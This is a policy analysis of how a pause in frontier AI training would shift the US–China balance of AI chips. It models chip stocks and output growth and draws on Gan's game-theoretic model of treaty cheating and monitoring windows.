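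Businesses would pay for all the new chips only if they could find enough work for models that had stopped improving. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, calculate that the chips made over two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models. Those agents could easily work more hours than all American knowledge workers combined.

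### If investors pull back

Investors have paid for many of these chips because they expect better models. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus to mean that its core business plan is to have AI build better AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. A pause would postpone that plan for everyone. Anthropic would not fall behind its American rivals, but its growth would be much slower than its shareholders had paid for.

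Anthropic's compute spending is growing faster than its revenue. It spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026, or 48% of revenue. The share rose to 58% in the third quarter, according to Dina (2026) in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's third-quarter spending at nearly $10 billion and reports that OpenAI's compute spending is tripling each year.

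Anthropic could probably survive a pause, because serving customers takes less than a third of its compute and brings in far more than it costs. It also had $131 billion on hand, enough to pay for compute at the third-quarter rate for more than three years. But the easiest way for it to save money would be to cut research spending, which would reduce demand for chips.

The big cloud companies have less financial room. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that combined capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter. They would then have to borrow, draw on savings or raise money from investors to keep building at that pace. Suppliers have also taken on some of the risk, as Broadcom did by backing Anthropic's $63 billion chip deal. If lenders lost confidence, spending could fall quickly.

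Customers might also spend less. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* describes American companies already moving routine work from expensive frontier models to cheap open-weight ones, whose trained parameters anyone can download. More companies might switch during a pause, because the best models would stop pulling ahead. Cheaper models generally need fewer chips for the same amount of text.

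Josh You estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the total computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from Epoch AI's figure of roughly sixfold in 2023. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect customers waiting for Nvidia's Rubin chips. Broadcom's shipments of Google's chips, however, doubled in a single quarter, measured by computing power.

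On this evidence, American orders would probably keep growing for the first year of a pause that stopped only the largest runs, because customers are waiting and the leading companies have contracts and cash. Over five years, I would expect growth to fall well below its present rate unless today's models proved useful for much more work than they do now.

A known end date would support demand, because companies would want chips ready when training resumed. But they would also have a reason to order late, since each generation is much faster than the last.

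### Why Chinese orders may hold up better

The Chinese government is willing to pay for chips that private investors might not fund. Tom's Hardware's *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid* cites a Bloomberg report that officials are drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan over five years. China Mobile and China Telecom, both state-owned, would run most of the data centres and link them into one grid by 2028. At least 80% of the technology would have to be domestic. Much of the money would come from government debt, so the plan would not depend on investors' expectations about the next generation of models.

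One American company, Anthropic, has committed more than twice the plan's $295 billion, though over a longer period. If half of the plan's money went on Ascend 950DTs at $32,000 each, it would buy about 4.6 million chips, or 2.3 million H100e. Spread over five years, that is about half of Huawei's 2026 output each year. The plan could keep Huawei's existing production lines busy, but other customers would have to pay for most of the growth.

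Chinese designers can also grow by replacing foreign chips. In *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, Deng (2026) reports a TrendForce forecast that foreign suppliers' share of China's AI server market will fall from 34% in 2025 to 21% in 2026. If Chinese companies gained the share that foreign suppliers lost, the market could shrink by about a sixth without reducing Chinese companies' sales. A pause might speed up this shift, because Chinese developers want Nvidia chips mainly for training.

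Huawei's price rise and its decision to shelve foreign sales suggest that it already has more orders than it can fill. Tom's Hardware cites an estimate that Chinese suppliers will cover only about 76% of domestic demand in 2030. American suppliers have unmet orders too, so the shortage alone does not make China's demand safer than America's. But Beijing wants a domestic chip industry whether or not it is profitable, and would probably keep supporting it through a pause.

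Beijing also wants businesses to use existing models. Its "AI+" programme aims for AI agents, applications and devices to reach more than 70% of the economy by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Rhodium Group considers these targets vague and hard to measure, but they show that officials are pushing for more inference, which a training-only pause would allow.

### The risk of idle data centres in China

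Zhao Haijun, SMIC's co-chief executive, has warned that China's rush to add capacity could leave data centres idle, and compared it to building highways before there is traffic. His warning is more credible because SMIC profits from the rush. ChinaTalk assumes that only a fifth of China's chips are working at any moment. If that is anywhere near right, many are already idle.

Private companies also account for much of the demand. Deng reports that China's largest internet companies are driving the growth in AI chips, and they could cut back if a pause made new data centres less profitable. Smaller developers are more exposed: in the periods shown in the table above, MiniMax's expenses were about six times its revenue and Z.ai's were nearly twelve times. Both spend most of their compute budgets on R&D, so they would need far fewer chips if investors stopped covering their losses. But their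 budgets are too small to affect national demand much.

Idle chips would be a waste of money during a pause, but they would add to the compute China had available when training resumed. Government purchases would also keep SMIC's production lines running, which would help its engineers improve yields. Huawei's software would benefit less, because developers have to use the chips to find faults.

### Whether frozen models would slow chip design

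Chip engineers can use AI models to write and check circuit designs, program test equipment and analyse factory data. During a pause they would keep the models they had but would not get better ones. Any estimate of how much this would slow them down rests largely on inference.

Nvidia would probably lose more from a pause than Huawei would. Nvidia's engineers have easier access to the best American models, so they would have gained more from further improvements to those models. Huawei has more catching up to do, and current models can already help with some of that work, such as adapting CUDA programs to run on CANN.

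American companies could make up for some of the loss by running more copies of existing models. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson measured how quickly OpenAI's researchers have found more work for AI agents, although better models probably explain part of the increase. Nvidia and its American partners have far more computing power for running these extra copies than Huawei does.

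Factory research depends less on the best models, because SMIC's engineers have to process wafers and measure the results, and a wafer takes months to finish. AI can help them choose what to try next but cannot shorten the wait by much. Companies could also keep training small defect-detection models, which would fall well below the size limit.

Frozen models would make little difference to chips during a two-year pause, because Nvidia's chips for 2028 are probably already well into development. Over five years, slower design work could reduce Nvidia's advantage over Huawei, but Nvidia would still benefit from TSMC's denser processes and a much larger supply of memory.

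## The compute balance after pauses of different lengths

Whether a pause narrows the hardware gap depends on how fast each country's chip output grows during it. A simple model can combine the estimates for chips, memory, machines and demand. Its results are illustrations, not forecasts, because some of the inputs are guesses and small differences in growth rates compound into very large gaps over five years.

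### A model of each country's stock

The model applies one rule to each country:

next year's stock = this year's stock − retired chips + the year's output

It needs four inputs:

- **Starting stock.** At the start of 2026, China had about 1.8 million H100e, which is ChinaTalk's count without rented chips. The United States had roughly 15 million. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the computing power added since 2022 went there, which would be 14.4 million of the 20 million H100e sold worldwide, and the model rounds this up.
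- **Output.** Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 880,000 H100e in 2026 and Nvidia to produce 23 million. The two companies stand in for their countries.
- **Retirements.** Each country loses 10% of its existing stock a year. This is an assumption. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that chips generally last several years, and that retirements have little effect on the total while sales are growing.
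- **Growth.** Each country's output grows by a fixed factor every year, which varies from case to case.

In 2026, China keeps 1.62 million of its 1.8 million H100e and gains 0.88 million, so it starts 2027 with 2.5 million. The United States keeps 13.5 million and gains 23 million, for a total of 36.5 million. The American lead grows from about 8:1 to about 15:1 in the year before the pause.

Nvidia's output is a fairly good stand-in for the computing power the United States gains. Nvidia shipped 65.5% of the leading designers' computing power in the last quarter of 2025, according to Voronoi's *Ranked*. Google was second and has grown quickly since, shipping 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Counting only Nvidia leaves out Google's chips, but it also includes chips Nvidia sells to other countries. If Nvidia's share of 65.5% and the American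 share of 72% both held in 2026, the United States would gain about 25 million H100e, only a tenth more than Nvidia's output.

All Chinese designers should produce about 1.1 million H100e in total. On these broader figures, American output is about 23 times China's, compared with 26 times for the two companies alone. The Chinese figures exclude imported and smuggled chips.

The model also counts chips when companies sell them, before they are installed. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) calculates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 were running if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six. Both countries would therefore have some chips not yet installed when training resumed.

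### Why an early lead fades

If a country's output has been growing 2.5-fold a year and continues to, its stock of chips grows at the same rate. After a five-year pause, the stock is 2.5^5, or about 98, times as large. Chips made before the pause are about 1% of the total, even if none have worn out. Chips made in the last year are 60% of it and chips made in the last two years are 84%, so the balance when training resumes depends almost entirely on output late in the pause.

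Old chips matter for longer when output grows slowly. If American output stayed at 23 million H100e a year, chips made before the pause would still be 19% of the American stock five years later.

Chinese companies' stock of AI chips can grow fast without becoming a larger share of the world's stock. Chip Briefing's *Weekly*, which uses a narrower count than ChinaTalk, shows their stock growing from 244,000 H100e at the beginning of 2024 to 1.16 million at the end of 2025, or about 2.2-fold a year. But the world's stock tripled in 2025 alone, and Epoch AI found that the share owned by Chinese companies had fallen.

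### How long Chinese output would take to catch up

Suppose American output starts at R times Chinese output. If American output grows by a factor of g(US) each year and Chinese output by g(China), the ratio after t years is R × (g(US) / g(China))^t. The two are equal when this reaches 1, which gives:

years to parity = ln(R) / ln(g(China) / g(US))

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Epoch AI rounds Huawei's deficit to 25-fold, so the numerator is ln(25), or 3.22. If Chinese output triples every year while American output stays flat, the denominator is ln(3), or 1.10, and parity takes 2.9 years.

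| Growth in American output | Years to parity if Chinese output triples each year | Years to parity if Chinese output doubles each year |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| 1.5-fold a year | 4.6 | 11.2 |
| 2.5-fold a year | 17.7 | Never |

The size of the initial gap matters less than the growth rates. If Huawei tripled its output each year, halving its initial deficit would bring parity only about eight months sooner with flat American output. If American output grew 2.5-fold a year, the smaller deficit would bring parity nearly four years sooner, but it would still take about 14 years.

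China would also match America's output before matching its stock. If Chinese output tripled each year and American output stayed flat, output would be equal after about three years and stocks after about four.

The American growth rates are easier to judge when converted to spending. Epoch AI reports that the computing power a dollar buys in AI chips has historically grown by about 30% a year. At that rate, flat output of computing power means that spending on chips falls by nearly a quarter each year, while 1.5-fold annual growth requires spending to rise by about 15% a year.

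Growth of 2.5-fold a year requires spending to almost double each year, which would multiply it by 26 over five years. Worldwide capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of the world economy. A 26-fold increase would take it to about a quarter of the present world economy. The American industry could keep growing 2.5-fold a year for another year or two, but it is very unlikely to do so for five years, with or without a pause.

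### Whether Chinese output could keep tripling

Huawei will make almost twice as many chips in 2026 as in 2025, but on Epoch AI's figures the average chip will be no faster, because the new 950 performs fewer operations per second than the 910C. The total computing power of the chips Huawei makes each year is therefore growing less than twofold, rather than tripling.

Tripling every year from 880,000 H100e in 2026 would give China 2.6 million in 2027, 7.9 million in 2028, 24 million in 2029 and 71 million in 2030. A shortage of memory would probably stop this growth first. Chinese HBM should support only about 1 million H100e in 2028, or perhaps 2.5 million if Beijing made CXMT use half its capacity for HBM. Even with 2.5 million, Huawei would need another 5.4 million H100e from chips with smuggled or slower memory to reach the 2028 figure. That is about 11 million Ascend 950PRs, compared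 with 750,000 in 2026. Huawei could design more chips around slower memory, but Epoch AI finds no sign of this in Huawei's roadmap through 2029.

Logic dies would be less of a problem at first. If SMIC made only 950s with 0.2 defects per square centimetre, 7.9 million H100e would take about 55,000 wafers a month. This is nearly three times what Nikkei's sources said China was producing early in 2026, but less than the 80,000 that Patel and colleagues forecast for SMIC in 2027. Beijing would have to give most of that capacity to AI chips.

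By 2030, SMIC would also have too few machines. Making 71 million H100e would take nearly 500,000 wafers a month at the same output per wafer, or about 190,000 a month if better yields and denser chips raised output per wafer 2.6-fold. American Affairs estimated that SMIC has enough ASML machines for about 70,000 wafers a month. At 2,000 wafers a month per machine, SMIC would need about 60 more machines even with the higher output per wafer, and Chinese toolmakers are delivering about five a year.

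Epoch AI's optimistic scenario of 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030 implies growth of 1.9-fold to 2.1-fold a year, so doubling each year is a reasonable upper estimate for the growth of Chinese output over several years. Output might triple in one year if Huawei obtained a large supply of foreign HBM or made far more chips with slower memory.

### China's share after three months, two years and five years

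The table assumes that a pause begins in January 2027 and that Chinese output doubles every year. The doubling assumption is generous to China because it would require 3.5 million H100e of output in 2028, and most of those chips would need memory from outside China's HBM factories.

Both countries produce at their average 2026 rate during a three-month pause in every case, because most of the wafers would already be in production. China's share is its percentage of the combined American and Chinese total, and the stocks and gaps are in millions of H100e.

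| Length of pause | American output | China's stock | American stock | China's share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the pause | | 2.5 | 36.5 | 6.4% | 34 |
| Three months | All cases | 2.7 | 41 | 6.0% | 39 |
| Two years | Flat | 7.1 | 73 | 8.9% | 66 |
| Two years | Grows 1.5-fold a year | 7.1 | 112 | 6.0% | 105 |
| Two years | Grows 2.5-fold a year | 7.1 | 225 | 3.1% | 218 |
| Five years | Flat | 52 | 116 | 31% | 64 |
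| Five years | Grows 1.5-fold a year | 52 | 420 | 11% | 370 |
| Five years | Grows 2.5-fold a year | 52 | 3,510 | 1.5% | 3,460 |

China's share of AI chips falls slightly during a three-month pause because it has 6.4% of the existing chips but makes less than 4% of the new ones.

After a two-year pause, China's share of compute would be larger only if American growth had slowed sharply. Epoch AI's forecast that Nvidia will produce nearly 100 million H100 equivalents in 2028 implies growth of about 2.1-fold a year. At that rate, China's share would fall to about 4%, even though its stock would have almost tripled.

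In the five-year case with American growth of 1.5-fold, China's share rises from 6% to 11% because its stock grows about 21-fold and the American stock about 12-fold. The absolute gap still widens. In the last year alone, China adds 28 million H100e and the United States adds 175 million. The gap narrows only when China adds more chips, after retirements, than the United States does. With flat American output, this happens in the fifth year, when the gap falls from a peak of about 77 million H100e to 64 million.

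A flat American industry is unlikely, because spending would have to fall every year while customers are still waiting for chips. Over five years, growth of about 1.5-fold is the most plausible of the three cases. Over two years, growth could easily be faster, since many orders are already under contract.

Chip retirements hardly affect these results. China's share in the middle five-year case would be between 10% and 12% whether no chips wore out or a fifth did each year. Uncertainty about China's present stock also matters less after a longer pause. Adding the million H100e that Chinese companies rent abroad would raise China's share after three months from 6% to about 8%, but it would add only about 1% to China's stock after five years.

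Chinese growth matters much more. If Chinese output grew only 1.5-fold a year, as American output does in the middle case, China's share would fall to about 4% after either two or five years.

### If the United States lifted its export controls

The table leaves out imports, which could change the result of a two-year pause more than any likely increase in Chinese production. McGuire considers a case in which Nvidia sells China 3 million H200s in one year and 4.5 million in the next. If these sales took place during the pause, China's stock at the end would be 14.3 million H100e instead of 7.1 million, and its share in the middle case would be 11% instead of 6%. Tripling Chinese output each year instead of doubling it would raise the stock only to 12.3 million.

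Sales might be smaller. The Carnegie Endowment cites an estimate that China would buy more than 2 million chips in a year without restrictions. Two million H200s a year would give China about 9% of the combined stock after two years.

Selling China more powerful chips would have a larger effect. IFP estimated that the United States would obtain 31 times as much new AI computing power as China in 2026 if no chips were exported or smuggled to China. If Washington allowed sales of the B30A, a version of Nvidia's Blackwell designed for China, the ratio would fall below four to one. In IFP's most aggressive case, where other American designers also sell comparable chips, China would obtain 1.1 times as much as the United States. If the ratio stayed at four to one throughout a long pause, China's share of the two countries' combined computing power would move towards 20%, however fast total output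 grew.

These cases also assume that Beijing would let the chips in, which it has mostly declined to do with the H200. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reports that Nvidia described itself as "effectively foreclosed" from China's data-centre market even with American licences.

Chip sales to China would matter most in a short pause because the imported chips would become a smaller share of its stock over time. Of the 7.5 million H200s in McGuire's case, about 5.2 million would still be working after five years, but they would make up only about 9% of China's stock if domestic output had doubled each year. Sales of chipmaking machines would matter most in a long pause because the machines raise the rate at which domestic output grows.

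Blablová and Rahman expected in 2025 that China would remain at least a generation behind in hardware unless export controls eroded or it solved several technical problems in record time. The same condition applies to a pause starting in 2027. If Washington instead stopped the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines, Chinese output might grow 1.5-fold a year or less, and China would probably fall further behind even over a five-year pause.

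### If the pause began in 2035

A five-year pause would be more likely to help China if it began in 2035, as in Plan A. China might start making chips with its own EUV machines during the pause, and American output might be growing more slowly by then. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, projects that growth in the world's AI compute will slow from about 2.2-fold a year now to 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because of the supply of EUV machines.

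Nobody has a good estimate of output in 2034, so these numbers are invented. Suppose American companies make 100 units of computing power that year and Chinese companies make 10. The American stock is 360 units and the Chinese stock is 25, which gives China about the same share as in January 2027. American output then grows 25% a year, while Chinese output doubles as new machines arrive.

Chinese output would catch up with American output in 4.9 years, just before the pause ended. China's stock would rise from 25 units to about 590, and the American stock from 360 to about 1,090. China would have 35% of the combined total, compared with 11% in the middle case for a pause starting in 2027.

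China would still have only about half as much total computing power as the United States, despite adding as much each year. At 1.25-fold growth, chips made before the pause would make up 19% of the American stock after five years. Slower growth makes it easier for Chinese output to catch up, but also prolongs the old American lead.

The result depends on Chinese output doubling every year. If Chinese EUV production began in 2044, at the late end of the AI Futures Project's range, Chinese factories would have to expand with DUV machines throughout the pause. If their output also grew 1.25-fold a year, it would still be a tenth of American output in 2040. One commenter in an online discussion thinks China has a serious chance of overtaking the United States in compute after 2030, partly because it might have EUV by then. Most published estimates put Chinese EUV later than that, but the argument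 is stronger for 2035 than for 2027.

### Published forecasts of national compute shares

Published estimates of China's current share of the world's AI computing power range from about 5% to 14%, largely because they count different things. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled and rented chips. In another estimate, Epoch AI used customs records to work out where chips ended up and found that China received about 10% of the computing power added since 2022, including chips made in China. ChinaTalk's total of 2.8 million H100 equivalents, which includes smuggled and rented chips, is about 14% of the world's stock.

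Estimates of China's share of compute depend on the unit as well as the choice of chips. Europe 2031 measures compute by the electrical power of data centres, in gigawatts (GW), and puts China's current share at about 11%. It acknowledges that the same stock would be only about 5% in H100e, because Chinese chips do less work per watt. Power is useful for planning electricity grids, but it makes the hardware gap look much smaller than it is.

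Europe 2031 forecasts that world AI compute will grow from about 30 GW at the start of 2026 to about 370 GW in 2031, when China will have about 15%, the United States slightly less than 70%, Europe about 5% and the rest of the world about 11%. China's share was lower in 2026. If Chinese chips stayed as far behind in efficiency as they are now, China's 15% of gigawatts would be about 7% of the world's H100e, or 8% of the American and Chinese total. Those shares would be lower if Nvidia's chips continued to improve faster than Chinese ones. Nvidia claims that Rubin does 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as Blackwell.

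The AI Futures Project's figures are similar for China but not for the United States. According to an earlier version of Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, the AI Futures Project expects the American share to fall from 87% in 2026 to 84% by the end of the decade, while China's rises from 11% to 16%. This leaves almost nothing for other countries. Europe 2031 forecasts a much larger share for them because it adds up the data centres that companies have announced in Europe, the Gulf states, India and elsewhere. American companies may own or rent many of those chips, in which case the two forecasts differ more on where the chips will be than on who can use them.

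Both forecasts build on *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), which supported the scenario *AI 2027*. They are therefore not independent evidence that China's share will rise. They also assume that AI training continues, so they are best compared with the cases in which American output keeps growing.

The research firm IDC forecasts slower growth for China than the model does. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports IDC's forecast that Chinese AI computing power will grow from 1,037 exaflops in 2025 to 2,782 in 2028 (an exaflop is 10^18 operations per second). If IDC measured speed on 16-bit numbers, that is an increase from about 1 million H100e to 2.8 million, or 1.4-fold a year. The model's figure for the same date is 7.1 million. IDC's starting figure may be too low, since a Chinese official later gave a total for the end of 2025 that was about 50% higher. But if IDC's 2028 figure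 proved right, China would have only 1% to 4% of the combined stock after a two-year pause, and the 4% assumes flat American output.

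## What a narrower compute gap would change during a pause and after it

China could make a pause harder to maintain even with fewer chips than the United States. If it secretly broke the agreement, American officials would first want to know how soon its models could reach the level where American models had stopped. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this problem mathematically, using two generic countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. Both pause for three years at the point where AI can do the engineering work of building new AI.

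### Why a secret advance gets faster

In Gan's model, the follower improves its AI through its own research, which speeds up as it gets more compute and better models. It also learns from the leader, for example through published papers or researchers who change jobs. Gan calls this diffusion. Each month, diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap, so it slows as the gap shrinks.

If both countries stopped improving their models and the follower secretly resumed at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. That is twice the leader's six-month lead because most of the follower's progress comes from diffusion, which fades as the follower catches up.

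But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, and Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months in each. A follower that cheats later has more chips to train on, so its catch-up time falls to 8.6 months if it cheats after one year and 5.7 months if it cheats after two, even though neither country's models have changed.

Inspectors would therefore have to find cheating faster as the pause went on. If they took ten months, the leader could still respond in time to cheating that began at the start of the pause. If the cheating began a year later, the follower would overtake the leader before inspectors found it.

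During a pause, the leader's models are frozen, so its chips don't affect how long China would need to catch up. As long as China's own stock of compute kept growing, American officials would have less and less time to respond, even if the gap in total compute widened throughout the pause.

### Working through the formula

If the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, its catch-up time in months is

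T = ln(1 + u) / δ

Here δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and u is how much faster diffusion is than the follower's own research at the start. A six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time imply that u is about 3.9 and δ about 0.132:

T = ln(4.9) / 0.132 = 1.59 / 0.132 = 12.0 months

If the follower's own research were twice as fast, u would halve to 1.95:

T = ln(2.95) / 0.132 = 1.08 / 0.132 = 8.2 months

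Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so doubling the speed takes four times as many chips. At Gan's growth rate, the number of chips quadruples in one year. The full model, in which research also speeds up as models improve, gives 8.6 months at that point, close to the simple formula's result.

China's stock would probably grow more slowly than this. Even if Chinese output doubled every year, the stock would grow only about 2.8-fold in a two-year pause, and the formula gives a catch-up time of about 9 months. After five years, the stock would be about 21 times as large and the catch-up time would be less than 5 months.

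A secret project could use only the chips that inspectors were not watching. If it had a quarter of the follower's compute, its research would run at half speed and it would take about 16 months to catch up. The chips that Epoch AI thinks smugglers had brought in by the end of 2025 would make up about a quarter of China's stock in January 2027. A complete count of those chips could therefore give American officials several more months to respond.

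### When monitoring costs too much

Gan then asks whether both countries would choose to keep the agreement. Each gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if its rival does not respond, and a country that keeps pausing while its rival advances gets 0.6. These payoffs depend on assumptions about how much each government values survival and control of AI, and about the risk of catastrophe, which Gan sets at 10% if both pause and 40% if both race.

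If inspectors catch a cheater in time, the other country restarts and both end up with 1.0. A country no longer gains by cheating once the chance of getting caught in time reaches about 32%, since 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5. About two-thirds of attempts would still succeed at that rate, so a country that wanted more protection would need more monitoring.

When the response window shrinks, inspectors have to monitor more closely to keep the same chance of finding a violation in time. Neither country will spend more on monitoring than it gains from cooperating, which is 1.5. At Gan's assumed cost of monitoring, that limit requires a window of at least 6.9 months. Catch-up time falls to 6.9 months in month 18.9, and from then on both countries would do better to race than to pay for monitoring.

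| Change to the main example | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |

"Supportable" means only that keeping the agreement can be in both countries' interests. Even then, each would race if it expected the other to.

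### A follower with more chips

The follower in the main example has much weaker hardware than China. Its own research runs at the speed that 1.7% of the leader's compute would allow, whereas China would have about 7% of the American stock in January 2027. Gan also tries stronger followers, which all start six months behind but depend less on diffusion. The table converts their research speeds into compute with the square-root rule.

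| Follower's compute as a share of the leader's | Catch-up time at the start (months) | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| About 7% | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| About 18% | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 6.0 | Never |
| 100% | 4.4 | Never |

Judged by compute alone, China best fits the 7% row, in which cooperation lasts only eight months. A follower with as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. If monitoring cost half as much, the two countries could begin an agreement, but Gan's equations imply it would last only about five months.

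More chips might also give China a reason to keep the agreement. The main example assumes the two countries would end a race with equal control over AI. If the leader would get 55% of the control, the follower gains less from cooperating and the last supportable month falls to 10.8. If the leader would get 45%, the last supportable month rises to 25.7. A narrower hardware gap could therefore shorten the response window while making China more satisfied with the deal. Gan does not link hardware to the division of control, so the model can't show which effect would be larger.

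China would also have to worry about American cheating. In the main example, China always has 12 months to respond. If that time shrank as American compute grew, cooperation could end in month 12.4.

The dates are illustrative, and Gan warns against reading them as estimates of how long a treaty would last. The values placed on survival and control are not based on evidence, and the baseline assumes that compute grows equally fast in both countries. The results also depend heavily on the risk of catastrophe. In one version, Gan uses the risks from the model's own scenario, where a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. At first the leader would rather let the follower win than restart the race, so its threat to respond is not credible. Cooperation can then be supported only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

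Gan also treats overtaking the leader's frozen models as decisive, which it might not be. In the main example, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the leader, but the leader restarts after three years with far more compute and is still the first to build AI that outperforms top human experts in every field. With a smaller hardware advantage, the leader might not regain its lead.

### Chips in one project and chips across a country

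When training resumed, the quality of a country's best model would depend more on how many chips one developer could use than on the country's total stock. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15%, a lead of five to one. But the American chips were spread across many companies. If China put two-thirds of its chips into one national project, that project would have 10% of the world's total, compared with 15% to 20% for the leading American company, which would reduce the American lead to at most two to one.

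The hardware gap is wider now. In January 2027, a Chinese project with two-thirds of China's stock would have about 1.7 million H100e, while an American company with a fifth of the US stock would have 7.3 million, more than four times as much. Suppose a five-year pause followed and Chinese output doubled every year. If American output grew 50% a year, the American company would end the pause with about 2.4 times as much compute as the Chinese project. If American output stayed flat, the Chinese project would have about 50% more compute than the American company, even though China would hold less than a third of the two countries' chips.

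CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, by Barath Harithas, also argues that concentrated compute matters more than national totals. Harithas thought China could already match the largest American training clusters of the time, which had about 100,000 chips. But he expected the strategy of concentrating chips to fail by 2030, when a single leading model might need millions of them.

During a pause, the number of chips needed to match the best existing model would stop rising while China's stock of chips kept growing. American companies could still start much larger training runs as soon as the pause ended, so China would find it easier to match the best model from before the pause than the models trained after it.

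Pooling China's chips would also be difficult. They are spread across many data centres, Nvidia and Huawei chips need different software, and companies use many of the chips to serve customers. Inspectors would probably notice if Beijing began moving most of them into one project. The American government could also pool chips, though it would have to take them from private companies or pay for them.

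Chips that a country isn't using for frontier training would still be useful during a pause. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage in compute at about nine to one and expects it to matter more as AI improves. Once AI systems do most AI research, a country with more chips can run more AI researchers and experiments at the same time. It can also run more AI workers for businesses and, if needed, the military.

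### Frozen and shared algorithms

If algorithms kept improving through a two-year pause at the rate Scher and colleagues cite, each chip could end up doing the work that nine did at the start. The ratio between the two countries' hardware would stay the same if both used the new methods, but a hidden cluster of 100,000 H100e would be as useful as 900,000 had been when the pause began. A freeze on algorithms would prevent this increase.

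If both countries had the same algorithms, hardware would be the main American advantage left, and Beijing would have more reason to bargain hard over chips and chipmaking machines. The AI Futures Project thinks neither country can stay far ahead in algorithms anyway. Researchers learn a lot from rivals' papers and from using their models, and companies hire one another's staff.

Sharing algorithms could also make cheating easier. In Gan's model, slowing either diffusion or the follower's own research by 10% gives the leader about 0.6 more months. Under the square-root rule, slowing the follower's research by that much requires cutting its compute by about 19%. Keeping algorithms secret might therefore be an easier way to gain time than restricting chips. But Plan A would speed up diffusion by making research transparent so that each side could check what the other was doing.

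China has many talented researchers, but they need chips to test their ideas. The AI Futures Project modelled a thousandfold increase in the number of top researchers and found that progress became only 25 times as fast, because experiments had to wait for compute. By that measure, two to four times as many researchers would help China very little. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, similarly calls better algorithms a "multiplier of compute, not a substitute for it".

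Harithas is less sure that this will last. Today's algorithms need huge numbers of chips partly because researchers developed them for the hardware they had. Chinese researchers have a strong incentive to find methods that need fewer chips, and they could test some of their ideas in experiments small enough to be allowed during a pause. American companies would probably copy a successful method. In *Silent Saboteurs*, Rhodium Group expected them to copy the efficient techniques that DeepSeek published in early 2025 and to keep building larger models.

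### Export controls as leverage

Many supporters of export controls think China will agree to a pause only if it expects to lose a race. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire argues that Washington should tighten its controls before it negotiates. He thinks this could extend the American lead from eight months to 18 to 24 months. Chinese leaders might then see limits on American AI as good for their own security, and fear of detection and retaliation would make them more likely to comply.

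When the US and Chinese governments met on AI safety in 2024, the United States sent technical experts to discuss shared risks, and China sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. McGuire, who led AI policy towards China on President Biden's National Security Council, concludes from this that Beijing currently sees safety talks as a way to get American technology.

Anthropic also argues that talks with China on AI safety are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large lead. It thinks tighter controls and action against the copying of American models could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. Anthropic competes with Chinese AI companies, so it would benefit commercially from the policies it recommends.

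Chinese officials may see American leverage as a reason to avoid a deal. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), Mark Beall describes telling someone in Beijing how the United States and the Soviet Union built up nuclear coordination. The person replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." McGuire reports that Chinese military strategists likewise blame arms control for weakening the Soviet Union. A larger American lead might make China more willing to negotiate, but it could also strengthen the suspicion that a pause is meant to preserve that lead.

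Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They still want Washington to threaten "throttling", but as a way to reach a mutual deal. For this to work, Beijing would have to believe that the pressure would ease once it signed. If Congress wrote the controls into law, the president would find it harder to promise this.

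Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, doubts that a large American lead would make AI safer. In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he argues that tighter chip controls would undermine cooperation, especially if governments want to verify an agreement with devices built into chips. American companies could put such devices in the chips they sell to China, but not in the chips Huawei designs to replace them.

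In an online discussion, someone who works on export controls replied to this kind of objection by arguing that China has already resented the controls for years, so lifting them now would give away the American advantage without restoring much trust. Another participant answered that the United States has plenty of leverage over China but very little of its trust, and that removing a harmful policy restores at least some.

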